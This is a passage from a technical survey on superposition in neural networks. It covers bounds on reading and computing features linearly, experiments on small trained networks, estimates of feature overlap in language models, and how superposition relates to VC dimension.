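Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed tolerance, linear access is possible with a width of order k² log d and impossible below order (k²/log k) log(d/k). Reading features linearly therefore requires roughly k times the width that basis pursuit needs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

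The first half of the proof assigns each feature a random direction and reads the feature along it, with no two directions overlapping by more than ε/k. At most k features interfere with any reading, so the total interference is at most ε. By the formula above, a width of 4k² ln(d)/ε² is enough.

The number of features still grows exponentially with width, but the growth is useful only when few features are active at once. With a width of 12,288 and a tolerance of ½, this construction holds 2 × 10¹³ features if at most five are active at once. If ten can be active, it holds about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 that perpendicular directions allow.

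The second half of the proof has to rule out every possible choice of directions and reading vectors. Showing that some directions must be close together is not enough, because features with close directions can still be readable. If "about cats" points along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the directions are only 45° apart, but the reading vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both features perfectly, since each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues constructed large sets of readable features whose directions are all nearly the same, though this requires some vectors to be much longer than others or than their useful part.

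Suppose, then, that a layer is narrower than the lower bound but allows linear access. The proof derives a contradiction in five steps.

1. Put the inner products v_i · w_j in a table with d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the others show how much feature j interferes with the reading of feature i. Because the vectors have only m entries, the table has rank at most m, which means that m of its rows are enough to build all the others.
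2. Alon's theorem says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. In a narrow layer, some pair must therefore interfere by more than ε/k. One such pair does not make a reading fail.
3. The theorem also applies to the smaller table for any group of d/(4k + 1) features. With a million features and k = 10, every group of about 24,400 contains an interfering pair.
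4. Connect every interfering pair with a line. Turán's theorem, a result about such networks of connections, implies that there are so many lines that some feature's reading receives large interference from at least 2k others.
5. At least k of these 2k features push the reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly those k are active, the error exceeds ε, which contradicts linear access.

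Adding a bias and an activation function hardly helps. Suppose features are either on or off, and a neuron computes ReLU(v_i · h + b_i), which should be positive exactly when feature i is on. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, v_i · h already separates them, with −b_i as the threshold. Garg and colleagues adapted their proof to thresholds and obtained a lower bound of the same order.

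This is consistent with the previous section, where ReLU decoders did much better than linear ones, because those comparisons used average error. The decoders still failed on rare inputs such as French texts about dogs, which a guarantee for every input must cover. Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for a tolerance below ½, a large number of features, and a k that grows no faster than log d. It does not apply to decoders with several nonlinear steps.

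### Guarantees for most inputs

The worst case requires k features whose interference all has the same sign. If signs are random, most of it cancels, and the total grows like √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a bound. Fix any set of k active features, with values between −1 and 1, and then draw all d directions at random. The probability that any of the d readings is off by more than ε is at most 2de^(−mε²/(2k)), so a width of

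$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

keeps it below δ. The width is now of order k log d, almost the same as for basis pursuit, although the decoder is linear.

For a million features, a tolerance of ½ and δ = 1%, the formulas give the following widths. The first row omits an unknown constant, so only its growth can be compared with that of the other rows.

| Decoder | What the guarantee covers | Width for k = 10 | Width for k = 30 |
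|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Every input | 115 × constant | 312 × constant |
| Linear | A given set of active features, with 99% probability | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| Linear | Every input | 22,000 | 199,000 |

The two linear results are compatible. Once the directions have been drawn, they are fixed, and some sets of active features will not be read back correctly. Vompa's bound implies that such sets are rare on average, while the lower bound of Garg and colleagues implies that they exist if the layer is too narrow.

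Vompa ran simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each setting. A refined version of the formula predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. These simulations also used random directions, and a trained network's directions may behave differently. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may point in similar directions. This overlap would help a decoder on most texts but cause errors on a text about Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

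Even typical interference can be too much for a linear decoder. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. If its directions were random and every active feature had the value 1, the interference in a typical reading would be about √(34/768) = 0.21. That is well below ½, but with so many features, about 140 inactive ones would still read above ½ on an average input, four times the number of active ones. Vompa's formula gives a required width of about 4,100. For basis pursuit, k ln(d/k) is only 210, so a nonlinear decoder might work with 768 dimensions.

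This matters for the autoencoder counts in the previous section. Vompa argues that a standard sparse autoencoder faces the limits of linear access because it estimates its features with one linear step and an activation function. A transformer has many layers, so it could in principle decode in several steps and use features that the autoencoder cannot read.

Vompa tested autoencoders that work in several steps, each time subtracting what they have already reconstructed and decoding what is left. On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing a layer's activations with a standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time for 32 steps, raised it by only 0.041. But another method, which adjusts all its estimates at each step, raised it by 0.132 after 16 steps, more than the standard autoencoder did. On the image model CLIP,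 both methods increased the share of variance explained from 70% to about 76%. Decoding in steps can improve reconstruction, but a better reconstruction doesn't show that the recovered features are the model's own.

### Overlaps in language models

To apply any of these formulas to a real model, we need to know how much its features overlap. Guha estimated this from the token vectors in the embedding table, assuming that features in later layers tolerate about as much overlap as unrelated tokens do. For each of 45 models, Guha rescaled the token vectors to length 1, calculated the overlap of every pair, and set ε to the mean overlap plus two standard deviations.

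The models fell into two groups, one with ε below 0.1 and the other with ε above 0.2. Most models in the second group use the same table for input and output. Guha left this group out of the capacity estimates because its token vectors are not close to perpendicular.

Llama 2 7B belongs to the first group, with a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0645. For that overlap, a version of the random-direction formula fitted to simulations allows only about 277 directions. Guha concluded that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance. To see what optimisation could achieve, Guha adjusted sets of up to 32,000 vectors numerically to reduce their largest overlaps, and found that the results roughly followed

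$$d = m\,e^{m\varepsilon^2/1.293}.$$

A version with more fitted constants gives Llama 2 7B room for about 40 million directions.

The comparison is flawed, however, because ε in the formulas is the largest overlap of any pair, whereas Guha's estimate is a level that a few per cent of pairs normally exceed. For random directions, the mean plus two standard deviations is about 2/√m however many directions there are. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.031, and the fitted random formula would then allow only about four directions, although one can easily draw 32,000. The apparent shortfall for Llama 2 7B therefore doesn't show that training improved on chance. Its ε is about twice the value for random directions, so by this measure its token vectors overlap more than random ones.

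The capacity estimates also depend heavily on the formula and on ε. The simpler formula above gives Llama 2 7B about 2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both formulas fit the optimised vectors well. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, 8,192, but Guha's estimates for them are 8 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10⁷, because the first has an ε of 0.100 and the second 0.044. Guha regards the absolute numbers as unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models, but given the problem with ε, even the comparisons seem doubtful.

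*How much superposition is there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much random directions would overlap instead of measuring a trained model. It finds each direction's largest overlap with any other and averages the results. With 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the average is 0.14. (The figure of 0.22 above is higher because it is the largest overlap between any two directions.) With ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the average is below 0.14. If the features of large models were spread out like random directions, any two would overlap only slightly even if there were trillions of them, but how well they could be read back from their sum would still depend on k.

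Guha's optimised vectors suggest that the best possible arrangement improves noticeably on a random one, although the post also argues that it would hardly do so. For 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the fitted formulas give a largest overlap of about 0.09 for random directions and 0.025 for optimised ones, compared with a Welch bound of 0.015. The post treats each direction as excluding a cap-shaped region of the sphere and counts how many of these caps fit without overlapping. This count is not an upper limit on the number of directions, because two excluded regions may overlap as long as neither contains the other's centre.

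Small overlaps are weak evidence of anything a model has learned. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers weakened a claim that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions after others observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models match a toy model in which squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m. The average squared overlap of random directions is also 1/m, so the match fits a crowded layer but doesn't imply a carefully arranged one. The survey also lists features that have no single direction, such as numbers that some models place along a spiral, and these formulas don't count such features.

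*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) directly compares trained directions with random ones. It covers 40 sets of directions from published models and autoencoders, with 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions. For each set, the researchers divided the average squared interference under the best possible linear decoder by the theoretical minimum, the square of the Welch bound. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while all 40 trained sets were 0.6% to 20% above it.

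The excess measures how unevenly the features share the layer's dimensions, since the minimum requires every feature to get an equal share. To find its source, Borobia and colleagues looked at autoencoders trained in the same way on a model with random weights. These were within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers tested, so the unevenness seems to come from what the model had learned rather than from how the autoencoders were trained. The unevenness may be useful if more important features get larger shares.

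The unevenness makes features harder to detect in the worst case. For each set of directions, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before at least one becomes impossible to detect reliably with any linear rule and threshold. This number was 4 to 40 lower for the trained sets than for random sets of the same size.

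## Does computing features cost more than storing them?

The layers described in the last two sections only had to carry existing features. A network also computes new features from old ones. For example, a layer that receives the features "in French" and "about dogs" may have to compute "a French text about dogs".

Researchers study this with a simple task. The input consists of d features, each on or off, with at most k on at once. The network must produce d′ new features, each the AND of two inputs, which is on exactly when both inputs are on. One ReLU neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons.

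### Sharing neurons among many pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that far fewer neurons are enough when few inputs are on. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of them are on. To read off the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both inputs.

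Suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads a random tenth of 1,000 inputs. About 100 neurons then read any given pair of inputs. If three inputs are on, the average output of those neurons is roughly as follows.

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| One member of the pair and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.03 |

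A threshold of ½ gives the right answer on a typical input, although there are about 50 pairs for every neuron.

The errors come from other active inputs that happen to reach the same neurons. If each neuron receives a fraction p of the inputs and one member of the pair is on, the other k − 1 active inputs add (k − 1)p to the average. Halving p halves this error, but only a quarter as many neurons then receive both members, so keeping the average equally reliable takes four times the width. The width therefore grows like 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. The number of inputs matters much less, because adding inputs only makes it more likely that some pair happens to get a set of neurons with a large error.

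For a fixed k, the theorem gives a width of order (log d)⁸/ε², and it holds for every pair and every input with at most k features on. It describes how the width grows rather than the width a real network would need. Shi and colleagues note that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width rises to order √d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An inactive input then arrives as a small error instead of an exact zero, and each neuron adds up the errors from all the inputs it reads. The inputs also need a clear margin between "on" and "off". Hänni and colleagues proved that if a linear threshold can only just separate these states for each of two features, there may be no single layer whose output lets a threshold do the same for their AND.

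### What a trained network does with the same task

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks, usually with 1,000 neurons, to compute all the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, of which three were usually on. The networks learned a different solution, in which every neuron reads every input. Each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

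For any pair of inputs, the signs of the weights sort the neurons into four groups: both positive, both negative, and two mixed groups with one of each. The read-out adds the average outputs of the first two groups, subtracts those of the two mixed groups, and multiplies the result by 4. Suppose the bias is 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

- If both inputs are on, only the neurons with two positive weights respond. Their output is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the read-out is 1.
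- If one input is on, the neurons with two positive weights and one of the mixed groups both output 0.15, and they cancel.
- If neither is on, all four groups output 0.05, and they cancel too.

Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. The solution broke down when about 10 or more of the 100 inputs were active.

Hänni and colleagues had used the same combination of groups to prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND readable. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that, in interpretability research, being able to read an AND from a trained network does not show that the network learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

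These designs use fewer neurons but not fewer parameters. Newgas's network had 1,000 neurons, but its read-out had ten million weights. He made the read-out large so that only the neurons would be scarce.

### A lower limit from counting bits

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines the case where parameters are limited too. It considers a single architecture that can compute any list of d′ ANDs, depending on its parameters. Its lower bound uses the same kind of counting as the finite-precision limit on VC dimension in the first section.

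1. Choose d′ different pairs of inputs. For each pair, consider the input on which those two features are on and all others are off. Each of these d′ inputs should turn on exactly one output.
2. Now vary the order of the outputs. If the list is "A and B" followed by "C and D", turning on A and B should activate the first output. If the list is reversed, it should activate the second. The d′ outputs have d′! possible orders, and each order is a different function.
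3. The architecture is the same for all these functions, so each one needs its own setting of the parameters. Parameters with B bits in total have at most 2^B settings, so 2^B must be at least d′!.
4. Taking logarithms, B must be at least log₂(d′!), which is approximately d′ log₂ d′ − 1.44d′.

For 100,000 new features, this is about 1.5 million bits, or 15 bits per feature. In effect, the parameters have to record which pair belongs to which output.

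Allowing some mistakes changes little. If the network may be wrong on a fraction δ of the d′ chosen inputs, with δ below one half, two orders could share a parameter setting when they differ on few of these inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore selected orders that pairwise differ on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs, as in an error-correcting code, and showed that at least ((1 − 2δ)d′)! such orders exist. With 100,000 features and a 10% error rate, the network still needs about 1.2 million bits. The choice of inputs matters because, if d′ is much smaller than the number of possible pairs, most inputs with two features on should activate no output, and a network that always outputs zero would be right on nearly all of them.

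To turn bits into width, suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, each with about m² weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. Its parameters then hold on the order of m² bits, so

$$m^2 \gtrsim d'\log d', \qquad\text{or}\qquad d' \lesssim \frac{m^2}{\log m},$$

where the signs ignore constant factors. For a width of 1,000, m² is a million and log₂ m is about 10, so the limit is about 10⁵ new features. The constants depend mainly on precision. For a single layer of 1,000 neurons that read 1,000 values, counting the orders exactly gives a limit of about 68,000 features at one bit per parameter and 875,000 at 16 bits.

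The number of features a network can store grows far faster with width than the number it can compute. If at most two features are on at once and the tolerance is ½, the random-direction construction in the previous section stores about 6 million features in 1,000 dimensions and about 4 × 10¹³ in 2,000. Doubling the width raises the limit on computed features less than fourfold.

The two results concern different resources. The storage result covers only whether an activation vector can show which features are on, not how many parameters are in the map that produces the vector. Adler and Shavit's result is about the number of parameters that determine what each new feature means.

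### A network that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any list of d′ ANDs without error when at most two inputs are on, using order √d′ log d′ neurons in a constant number of layers. This exceeds their lower limit by a factor of only √(log d′). For 100,000 features, ignoring constants, the formulas give about 5,300 neurons for the network and 1,300 for the lower limit, compared with 100,000 at one neuron per AND.

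Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one pair, the network works as follows.

1. A linear map estimates the original inputs from the compressed vector.
2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network sends both members of the pair to this channel, where each neuron adds them and subtracts 1.
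3. The average over a channel gives an estimate of its AND. The network encodes these estimates in a new compressed vector and uses biases and ReLUs to turn small errors back into exact zeros.

The maps in these steps pass through long lists of d or d′ numbers, but the network doesn't have to be that wide, because consecutive linear maps can be multiplied together in advance. The finished network contains only m × m tables of weights.

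An input that belongs to many pairs would feed many channels and cause too much interference. When an input appears in more than about d′^(1/4) of the ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead give it a reusable random set of neurons, much as Hänni and colleagues do. Pairs of one common and one rare input need a third method.

The construction scales poorly with the number of active inputs. Allowing k active inputs adds a factor of order k2^k log d, and k2^k is already 10,240 for k = 10. According to Shi and colleagues, later work by Adler and others found signs of output channels in the weights of small networks trained on ANDs, so training can produce at least this part of the design.

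### What the limit leaves out

Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, not to a single function fixed in advance. Computing every pair of inputs in a standard order is one such fixed function. It can be described in a short sentence however many outputs it has, and the parameters don't have to record which pairs to compute.

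This is why the construction of Hänni and colleagues can go below the limit. With inputs in superposition, it makes all of roughly d²/2 ANDs readable at a width of order √d. For d′ outputs, that width is of order d′^(1/4), whereas Adler and Shavit's bound is at least √d′. Both results can hold because the construction computes one function, while the bound applies to a whole family. A later layer that needs a particular selection of those ANDs has to specify it in its own parameters.

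The bound also assumes that the order of the outputs matters, which may not always be true. If the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, there are fewer functions to distinguish. Specifying 100,000 of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs takes about 361,000 bits, or 3.6 per feature instead of 15. If the network has to compute all the pairs, only one set is possible, so specifying it takes zero bits. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their main result may overstate the limits on tasks where order is irrelevant.

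The bound's implications are less clear for a language model, which computes one function after training. Adler and Shavit suggest counting the functions that the same architecture would learn from differently shuffled versions of its training text. If every sufficiently different shuffle of r words led to a different function, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. Adler and Shavit do not prove that the functions would differ, and this seems doubtful, since training on shuffled text might mostly teach a model how often each word occurs.

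### Fitting many small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from simple AND computations to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, that share the neurons of one large network. They concluded that the number of circuits that fit depends on the circuits' total parameter count, not their total neuron count. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects errors in some of their calculations for networks with several layers and reaches the same main conclusion.

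Suppose there are Q circuits, each s neurons wide, and at most k of them are active on any input. The large network has the same number of layers and a width of m. It represents each circuit neuron by several of its own neurons and reads the value back by averaging them. The corrected calculation gives a maximum of about

$$Q \approx \frac{m^2}{k^2s^2}$$

circuits, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each layer of a circuit has s² weights and each layer of the large network has m², so all the circuits together cannot have more weights than the large network. The 2024 post puts this as "There is no superposition in parameter space". The formula comes from one particular construction, but both posts argue that information theory rules out doing much better, because the large network's parameters have to specify every circuit.

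A network 10,000 neurons wide can fit 1,000 circuits that are each 10 neurons wide if the circuits don't share neurons. Fitting 10,000 circuits would require sharing, because together they have 100,000 neurons per layer, ten times as many as the network. But they have only 1% as many weights as the network.

The main difficulty is noise that builds up from layer to layer. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, those signals pass through the inactive circuits' weights and leak back into the active circuits. Because a circuit's weights remain in the network even when it is inactive, all Q circuits contribute to the noise. Without a way to suppress it, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Qs/m) per layer, which is 3.2 in this example.

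The construction uses the flat part of the ReLU to suppress this noise. This requires inactive circuits to output zero and to stay at zero under a small disturbance, so that noise can pass only through the few neurons in active circuits. The typical error in the second layer is then about √(kQ)·s/m. With two active circuits, this error is 0.14 of the signal for 10,000 circuits and is as large as the signal for 500,000 circuits, which together have half as many weights as the large network. Requiring that no input cause a large error makes the limit stricter and accounts for the k² in the formula.

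Hänni and colleagues dealt with the same problem in long chains of Boolean operations by adding layers that clean up errors between steps. They estimated that a network of width m could then carry out sparse computations with about m^1.5 features at each step, though they only sketched the proof.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The best-studied test of whether training finds such solutions is a small network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Researchers have disagreed about what the network does. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three main papers, so the later two partly revise his earlier work.

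In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero on any given example. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A direct connection carried the inputs around the layer of neurons and added them to its output, which left the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs. The trained network did better than it would have by giving 50 inputs a neuron each and ignoring the rest, and each neuron contributed to several outputs. They called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than superposition should, but they could not settle the question.

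Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct connection. This connection passed the inputs through 100 fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons therefore had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where x is now the whole list of inputs and M is a table of small numbers describing this unintended mixing.

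The obvious strategy has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, because each ignored input causes an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing by setting M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat this loss. A network trained with mixing also returned to it immediately when training continued without mixing. With random mixing tables, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again.

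These experiments are strong evidence that the original network's advantage came from the mixing, though they don't fully explain how. Hand-built weights derived from M alone beat the obvious strategy by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues also note that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

### Changing the loss function

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). Trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

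The exponent applied to the errors can determine whether a network does better by ignoring one function or by sharing its capacity between two. Suppose the network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on the other, or an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so ignoring a function gives the lower total. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so sharing gives the lower total.

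Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the network treated the functions by dividing the standard deviation of the functions' errors by their mean. The ratio was 0.999 when the network was trained with squared error and about 0.03 when it was trained with the fourth power of the error. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 gave a ratio between 0.028 and 0.046. The best strategy they tested that did not share neurons had 26 times the loss of the network trained with the fourth power.

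They also worked out how the network does it. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights are close to the linear map that best undoes the input weights. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the network's largest output always switched to the second input.

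Given each input's set of neurons, three numbers describe the network well: the weight for neurons in the set, the weight for neurons outside it, and the output scale. A network rebuilt from the sets and these three numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Using sets designed by hand to overlap as little as possible gave 1.12 times the loss, so the particular sets learned in training don't seem to matter much.

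The network is only approximately correct. Its outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking every output also reduces the interference that active inputs cause in the outputs for inactive ones. Still, the result is good evidence that a trained network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It has more parameters than functions, though, since its two sets of weights contain 10,000 numbers, or 100 per function.

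Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar arrangement in a small network trained to identify which inputs were active, rather than to compute a function of their values. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records which items are in a set by marking a few positions for each item. The trained network similarly used a small set of neurons for each item.

We know less about whether large networks work this way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similarly even errors in a network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, but did not check whether it used the same mechanism. All these networks also have only one layer of neurons, so they avoid the noise that appears from the second layer onwards when circuits share neurons. A large network that computes in superposition over many layers would need some way to remove that noise. In a separate study, which Borobia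 and colleagues mention as one sign of this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and reported evidence that the models correct errors in specific features.

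## Does superposition show that VC bounds are too low?

The argument that VC bounds are too low starts from the idea that a small network can imitate a larger one. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" whose features do not interfere with each other. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, took the idea further in a 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that in the strongest version of the hypothesis, there is an "upstairs model" with sparse connections and interpretable neurons, and the network we can inspect is its shadow. Training would then in effect search very large sparse networks for one that compresses well into a small dense one. Olah thought this might explain why researchers have gained little from designing sparse networks themselves.

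If so, a VC bound seems to measure the wrong network, because it depends on the parameters of the small network, while the behaviour comes from one that may have a hundred times as many neurons. Trenton Bricken used a similar picture on the Dwarkesh Podcast when he claimed that language models are under-parameterised. He was trying to explain why larger models learn more from the same data. He argued that a model of the whole internet has to compress so much that it takes on noisy interference, and that a bigger model can keep its representations cleaner.

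Olah told Fridman that the number of parameters probably sets an upper bound on how many concepts fit into a network, because weights still have to connect the concepts to each other.

### What would contradict a VC bound

A VC upper bound is a theorem about all the functions that an architecture can compute. To contradict it, someone would have to find a set of inputs larger than the bound and, for every possible labelling of that set, parameters that produce that labelling. Superposition researchers instead count the features in the activations of a trained network, whose parameters are fixed.

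A small network cannot exceed the theorem's bound by imitating larger networks either. If it could imitate every network of some larger architecture closely enough to give the same yes/no answers, it could produce every labelling that the larger architecture can. The upper bound on the small network's VC dimension would then apply to the larger architecture too. So if the larger architecture's VC dimension exceeds that bound, the small network can imitate only some of that architecture's networks.

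A smaller network may be able to represent sparse members, because they take fewer bits to specify. For example, a layer might have 100,000 neurons, each connected to 10 of the 100,000 neurons in the layer before. Recording which 10 takes about 144 bits per neuron, or 14.4 million bits for the layer, not counting the values of the weights. A dense layer of 3,000 neurons has nine million weights, so 1.6 bits per weight would be enough to record the connections. That is less than the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that trained transformers have stored in several experiments. If each of the 100,000 neurons were connected to all 100,000 neurons in the layer before, the layer would have 10¹⁰ weights. Storing even one bit for each would take more than 1,000 bits per weight in the small layer.

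A small dense network could therefore imitate a much wider sparse one without exceeding any classical limit, because the wider network doesn't necessarily contain more information. Adler and Shavit conclude that their lower bound on parameters also applies to any sparse sub-network that does the same job, so computing d′ features takes at least on the order of d′ log d′ parameters however sparse the network is.

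### Exponentially many features have a small VC dimension

The two counts can also be compared directly. A feature that is either on or off is a yes/no function of the input, so d such features form a class of d functions. By the finite-class bound from the first section, that class has a VC dimension of at most log₂ d.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the width m. A set of N features can shatter at most log₂ N inputs, so this limit grows only linearly with m. For example, there can be about e^(mε²/4) random directions that overlap by at most ε, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 0.36mε². With a width of 12,288 and ε = 0.1, there are 2 × 10¹³ directions, and a set with one feature per direction can shatter at most 44 inputs. A single threshold unit that reads the same layer has a VC dimension of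 12,289.

Sparsity lowers the figure further. To shatter v inputs, the features must include one for every subset of those inputs. Each input belongs to half of the subsets, so at least 2^(v−1) features must be on for it. If at most k features can be on at once, v is at most 1 + log₂ k, however many features there are. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million units in use, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Those units could shatter at most nine tokens if each token had no more than 300 active units.

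Adding sparse features to a layer therefore barely changes the VC dimension of the set of features. Classical theory instead limits the number of features through the growth function. If each feature can be read by a single threshold unit, it corresponds to one of the labellings that such a unit can produce, and Cover's formula counts those labellings. This count is usually far larger than the width or the VC dimension.

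### A thousand features in two dimensions

For example, a layer of two neurons can represent N inputs as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with each neuron giving one coordinate. Feature i is "this is input i".

The inner product of the activation vector with the position of point i is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for input i and at most cos(2π/N) for any other input. A threshold between these two values reads feature i correctly. Geometrically, a straight line can always separate any one of the points on the circle from the others. Two neurons can therefore hold 1,000 features, or a million, with one threshold for each.

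Yet half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the points on its yes side form an unbroken arc. Any labelling of three points on the circle fits this pattern, but the labelling yes, no, yes, no of four points does not, so no half-plane produces it. With N points, an arc can start at any of the N points and have any of N − 1 lengths. Adding the labellings "all yes" and "all no" gives N(N − 1) + 2. For 1,000 points, that is 999,002 of about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings. The 1,000 features use 1,000 of those 999,002. The features alone cannot shatter even two points, because no feature is on for both, so their VC dimension is 1.

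Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, give a general form of the example. They arrange yes/no functions in a table with one row for each function, one column for each input, and entries of +1 or −1. The sign rank of the table is the smallest number of dimensions in which thresholds without a bias can reproduce every entry. The circle features have +1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. For four or more inputs, this table has VC dimension 1 and sign rank 3. (A bias does the work of one dimension, so this corresponds to a layer of width 2.)

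The price is precision. The reading for the right point exceeds the reading for its neighbours by

$$1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{N}\approx\frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}.$$

This gap is also the distance from the point to the polygon formed by the other points, which is how Alon and colleagues define the margin.

| Points, N | Labellings half-planes can produce | Margin | Binary digits needed to resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
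| 10 | 92 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 0.0020 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999,002 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 36 |

Bfloat16, a number format common in training, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so with 1,000 points it would round the readings for a point and its neighbours to the same number.

Most of this requirement comes from reading each feature with one threshold. Shi and colleagues give a limit for any decoder. If every coordinate lies between −R and R and values closer than δ are indistinguishable, then m coordinates can encode at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable messages. For 1,000 messages in two coordinates between −1 and 1, a resolution of about 0.065 is enough. A 32 by 32 grid of points achieves this with only five binary digits per coordinate. But no single line can separate an interior point of the grid from all its neighbours, so the decoder would need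 several steps.

Extra width can also replace precision. By the random-direction formula, 111 dimensions are enough for 1,000 directions that overlap by at most ½. When one feature is on at a time, this leaves a margin of at least ½. Perpendicular directions would need 1,000 dimensions and leave a margin of 1. The number of features is the same in all three cases.

### When several features are active

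On the circle, only one feature is active for any input. Alon and colleagues also cover inputs with up to k active features, for which the sign rank is exactly 2k + 1 if there are enough features. With biases, a layer of width 2k can therefore support any number of features, each readable by one threshold.

A polynomial shows how this is possible. Number the features 1, 2, 3 and so on. If features 2 and 5 are active, take

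$$p(t)=\tfrac12-(t-2)^2(t-5)^2.$$

The polynomial p(t) equals ½ at t = 2 and t = 5, and is negative at all other whole numbers. It expands to −t⁴ + 14t³ − 69t² + 140t − 99.5. The first coefficient is −1 for every pair of features, so the layer only has to store the other four, (14, −69, 140, −99.5). To read feature 3, a neuron weights them by 27, 9, 3 and 1, the powers of 3, and adds a bias of −81. The total is p(3) = −3.5, so the feature is off. For feature 5, the same calculation with powers of 5 gives ½, so it is on.

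Four neurons can thus record which two of 1,000 features are active. The earlier construction based on random directions needs about 440 dimensions to guarantee this with a tolerance of ½. The two results don't conflict, because the polynomial's coefficients are not a sum of one direction for each active feature. The polynomial also needs about 41 binary digits of precision, because with 1,000 features, terms of order 10¹² must cancel to leave ½.

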